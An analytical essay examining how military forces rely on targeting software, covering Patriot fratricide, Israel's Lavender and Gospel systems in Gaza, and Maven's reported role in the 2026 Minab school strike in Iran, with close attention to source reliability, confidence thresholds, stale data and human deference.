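Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 2003 campaign, according to the Defense Science Board, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in total, so 18% of them hit a friendly aircraft. The second rate is much higher because real targets were rare, as with the launchers in Region A.

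Neither percentage is a reliable forecast. If such accidents occur independently, two in one war are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in a war of that size. The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight. Accident investigations don't cover cases where a crew trusts the software and stops a real missile, or correctly ignores a false track. So they can't show whether people trust these systems too much or too little overall, or whether slower firing would have saved lives on balance.

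More recent cases show that modern forces still misidentify their own aircraft, but like the earlier cases they don't give a rate, because there is no count of correct identifications and near misses. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, which The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes to many problems, some of them systemic. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 through what the military called "incorrect targeting", according to Phillips (2026) in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*.

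### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes report, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and a memorandum in the US Department of Defense file shows that Carlucci directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Crist promised to correct the order that labelled all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. Fogarty recommended that the query area follow the selected aircraft, and that crews practise with simulated airliners flying close to hostile targets.

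After the Tornado was shot down, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The displays, at least, took a long time. In March 2018, 15 years after the shootdowns, Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* reported that the manufacturer was working on the displays' first redesign in decades.

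## Reports from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

The officers who investigated the Vincennes had the ship's data tapes and could question its crew. No comparable record is public for the software that armies have used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Most of the evidence comes from official statements and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Named spokespeople usually describe the rules, which soldiers may not have followed. Anonymous officers can describe what they did, but readers can't tell how typical it was or whether the officers have a grievance. Slides, press releases and recordings are harder to dispute, though they seldom cover individual decisions.

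### Lavender's ratings

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. They said one such system, Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people.

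A rating like this is a confidence score, and the army needed a threshold to turn the scores into a list of suspects. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the threshold changed with the demand for targets. On days when too few people scored above it, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the threshold was low, the people marked included police officers and civil defence workers.

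Some of these claims have better support than anonymous testimony. Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The speaker, "Colonel Yoav", described software that finds people who resemble known militants, and said "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The colonel added that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the unit ranked people and chose a cut-off, but it took place before the war, so it can't show how officers used the ranking in Gaza.

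The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group. This supports Abraham's account, though Abraham and the Post may have shared some sources.

### What the 90% referred to

According to Abraham's sources, the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

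Checking a random sample was a sound way to test the system. If staff checked 300 people, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points in either direction. But the result applied only to the threshold, definition and conditions at the time of the check, all of which could change.

Suppose the original threshold selected 10,000 people, 90% of them militants, and a lower threshold added 5,000 more, 60% of them militants. Accuracy for the whole list would fall to 80%, and an officer who accepted all the new names would be wrong about four in ten of them. Anyone still relying on the 90% figure would be overconfident, even though the software had not changed.

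The size of the list also limits how accurate it could have been. If 90% of the 37,000 people on it were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. But if the two groups had only 30,000 members between them, even a list that included every member would have been only 81% accurate. The true number is uncertain. In a statement on such tools, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) says only that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants. Even at 90% accuracy, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. They were only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, so a very low rate of false alarms could have produced that many errors. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

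Lavender's scores also depend on how a militant is defined. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on such examples measures how closely someone resembles a broader group than fighters, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 90% would not mean a 90% chance that the person was a lawful target.

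Lavender relied partly on phones, which people in Gaza kept losing, replacing and giving to relatives as the war went on. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If phones began to change hands more often after an early check, that check would have missed many of these errors.

### The 20-second check

Abraham's sources said that, for suspected junior militants, the only identity check was whether the target was male. The armed wings have no women members, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and that telling a man's voice from a woman's took little time. The strike then depended on an assessment of harm to civilians.

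This check could catch only a small share of the errors. If ten people in a list of 100 are there by mistake, and two of the ten are women, the check removes those two and leaves eight mistakes among 98 names. It can't detect that a man was listed by mistake because he is using his brother's old phone.

A shortage of time doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. Checking 60 targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. At three minutes each it would take three hours, which is a heavy load for one busy officer but manageable if the army assigned more people. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time.

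The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender, or from Gospel, which recommends buildings, could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the division responsible for Gaza attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

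In a footnote citing the Post, *What is Human in Judgment?* calls the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and suggests that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. This inference is plausible and fits B.'s account of a moving threshold, but the Post's report, as the NZ Herald printed it, doesn't mention accepted confidence levels. It describes reduced corroboration and supports the claim that staff sometimes checked only the target's sex.

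### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejects most of this. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it says that an analyst must examine each target independently, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and that an operational commander decides whether to strike.

| | Abraham's anonymous officers | The Post's anonymous sources | The IDF's public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
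| What Lavender is | A system that rates people from 1 to 100 | A system that gives people a percentage score | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Check on identity | For junior suspects, only that the target was male | One piece of human intelligence, sometimes none | Independent examination by an analyst, then an officer's approval |
| Time for the check | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | Not given |
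| Expected civilian deaths | For junior suspects, one fixed limit at a time | Higher limits than in earlier wars | A separate assessment for each strike |

Some of these accounts can both be true, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two sides partly compatible, and says the main issue is how much vetting follows the machine's initial screening. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that targeting procedures are thought to vary between sectors and commanders, so one officer could have spent 20 seconds on a case while another spent five hours.

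Accounts of what Lavender does are harder to reconcile. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Sources in both investigations described such a prediction, and so, in effect, did Colonel Yoav. Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, said that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, which would in effect make a database of supposed members a list of potential targets.

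### Deference or policy?

An officer who approves a strike because software recommended it may be trusting the software too much, or may be carrying out a policy from superiors who know how often it is wrong and have accepted those mistakes. Training against automation bias might help an officer who overestimates the software, but it would do little to change the decisions of one who knows that 10% of the targets are mistakes and has permission to proceed anyway.

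Most of Abraham's evidence points to policy decisions that did not depend on anyone believing Lavender was infallible. The army measured the system's error rate before it approved wider use, and the officers knew the result. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. When superiors demanded more targets, staff lowered the threshold.

Officers also showed signs of deferring to the system. B. said they checked more carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people who work with highly accurate automation. B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That comparison doesn't justify dropping the human check. A grieving analyst working alone might well make more mistakes than the software, but the army could also have used both, or not acted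 on doubtful cases.

Junior staff made some of the choices that looked like policy. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one source added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home. The source did this "of my own accord", later considered it a serious decision, and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. In the Israeli experiments, personnel approved fewer strikes when software recommended them, but each participant judged one recommendation without a standing authorisation or a superior asking for more, so the experiments can't show what the same people would do under those pressures.

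Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on a machine. The Post reports that analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders' daily intelligence reports did not show whether a potential target came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and he doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew the difference. Without that information, a commander can't weigh a prediction by its confidence score. These critics may have had other reasons to complain, since the unit's leadership had removed several people it considered resistant to AI.

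The limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Suppose the army struck 100 homes under a limit of 15, and Lavender was right about 90 of the targets. The limit would allow up to 1,500 other people in those homes to be killed, in addition to the ten misidentified targets. If Lavender had made no mistakes and the army had not struck those ten homes, the maximum would still have been 1,350. Lowering the limit to five, as B. said the army did for a time, would have cut the maximum for all 100 homes to 500.

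These figures are the most deaths the reported rule would allow, not estimates of how many people died. The IDF denies that it approved strikes by category and says it weighs expected harm against military advantage in each case. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* treats civilian deaths as a result of both the weapons and how commanders use them, including their thresholds for collateral damage. If the reported limits are accurate, a better classifier would have prevented only a small part of the harm.

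### Gospel and the traffic light

Gospel's recommendations go more directly to commanders. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) reports that brigade and division commanders receive them and can confirm or reject them with analysts' help, though it warns that very little about Israel's AI programs is public. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had found 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that the system then generated 100 a day. Kohavi is a named official with direct knowledge, but he had also been a strong supporter of AI in the army. His figures don't show how many of the targets were genuine.

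Several accounts describe a colour-coded estimate of harm to civilians. An academic quoted by The New Arab attributes it to Gospel and says red means that a strike would kill too many civilians to be justified, while green means it would not. The Post has a more detailed account from a soldier whose unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, but doesn't identify the software as Gospel. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the light was green, and staff could pass the building to a commander for a decision.

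The soldier objected that phones can be switched off or out of power, and that children often don't have one. If a district normally has 10,000 residents and analysts estimate that 2,000 are still there, estimated occupancy is 20% and the light is green. But if the phones represent only half the people present, the true figure is 40%, well above the limit.

An average for a district can also be wrong for every building in it. If four apartment blocks normally house 20 people each, and three are now empty while the fourth is full, average occupancy is 25% and all four get a green light. A percentage also doesn't show how many people are at risk. At 25% occupancy, a house for eight has two people in it and a tower for 200 has 50.

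The method may still be useful as a rough first sign that an area has emptied. According to the soldier, telephoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower. The colour shows no margin of error, though, so a commander who sees only green can't tell a careful count of 3% from a poor guess of 25%.

### Ukraine

Ukraine also uses software that recommends actions. *What is Human in Judgment?* names three such systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which also gather battlefield sensor data and let users search it. The paper draws partly on Ukraine's defence ministry, which knows its tools well but has an interest in presenting them favourably.

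This description explains what the systems are for, but not how Ukrainian commanders treat their recommendations. It omits whether the recommendations come with confidence scores, what threshold applies and how often commanders reject them. An army at war has good reason to keep such details secret, so the omission is not evidence that the scores don't exist.

Documented practice mostly involves signs of reliability other than confidence scores, such as the time stamps on the American "points of interest" and the Ukrainian weapon maker's view that autonomous targeting works where the enemy is not using camouflage. The claim about camouflage is one manufacturer's opinion, but a rule about conditions has an advantage over a score because people can apply it even when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

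A Ukrainian drone developer said that the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The developer is an informed outsider who did not witness the strike.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven brought senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days to reach them.

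A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure how long anyone had to consider each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare attacks on fixed sites long before a war. Early preparation gives staff more time to check a target, but their information may be older by the time of the strike.

In the Lieber Institute article *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett attribute to US Central Command a much higher figure of 1,000 targets generated per hour. If the figure is right, it presumably counts candidate targets, not attacks. Dorsey and Moffett also ask why so many civilians died, reportedly about 1,700, if AI makes targeting more precise. One possible answer is that the number of strikes can grow faster than the error rate falls. An army that hits the wrong target in 2% of 100 strikes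 makes two mistakes, but if it lowers the error rate to 1% and carries out 1,000 strikes, it makes ten. The death toll is therefore a reason to worry about the number of strikes, but it doesn't show whether Maven made each one more or less accurate.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

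The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved in it, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN). Members of Congress called for the investigation's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, and they appear not to have been released by early December.

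The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes too far, because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of them. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) lists similar causes, but it also relies on Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm them.

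EconoTimes relays a further claim from Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both claims could be true, because software can work as designed and still recommend a site based on an old record. Palantir has a strong interest in the answer, and its statement doesn't show that the software performed well.

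David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believed a human took the final decision, but he did not claim to know the details. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. Even if a human did decide, it is unclear what that person knew and how much they checked.

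### A score, old data or ignored warnings?

Bloomberg does not list a badly calibrated confidence score among the causes. The important question was whether the site was still a military target, and a score for what an image shows doesn't measure that.

**Outdated data** has the best support, since it appears in Bloomberg's account from officials and in several other reports. Such errors would be easier to notice if each database entry had a confidence figure that fell with age. Suppose 2% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After ten years, an entry that was certain at first has only an 82% chance of still being right. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chance must be above 90% to justify an attack, so the entry would need rechecking first. Nobody has published the real rate of change, but an army could estimate it by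 rechecking a random sample of old entries.

The evidence about **ignored warnings** is less consistent. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, reported in July that senior commanders had knowingly bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was out of date. The Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment, citing the ongoing investigation. The Decoder said the military had missed a note that the site was a school. If commanders saw a warning and overrode it, they already knew the intelligence might be wrong, and a better display would probably not have helped. If nobody read the note, showing it to the person approving the strike might have prevented the attack.

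To judge an override, an investigator would also need to know how common such warnings were. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence. Staff would soon learn to click past it, as people do with routine computer alerts. But if each recheck took ten minutes, ten analysts could have rechecked all 600 in ten hours. The site was a fixed building, and the United States had some control over when the war began. If the site was on the target list before the war, the people responsible had far more time than the captain of the Vincennes.

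**Over-reliance on AI** could again mean deference or policy. Analysts may have assumed that Maven had already checked how recent its information was. Or the headquarters may have relied on the software because staff cuts had left nobody available to check. Erfan and Dnevni avaz both report that the Pentagon had reduced the staff responsible for protecting civilians. The unpublished investigation could settle much of this if it records the date of the last image, what Maven displayed, and who saw the warning and when.
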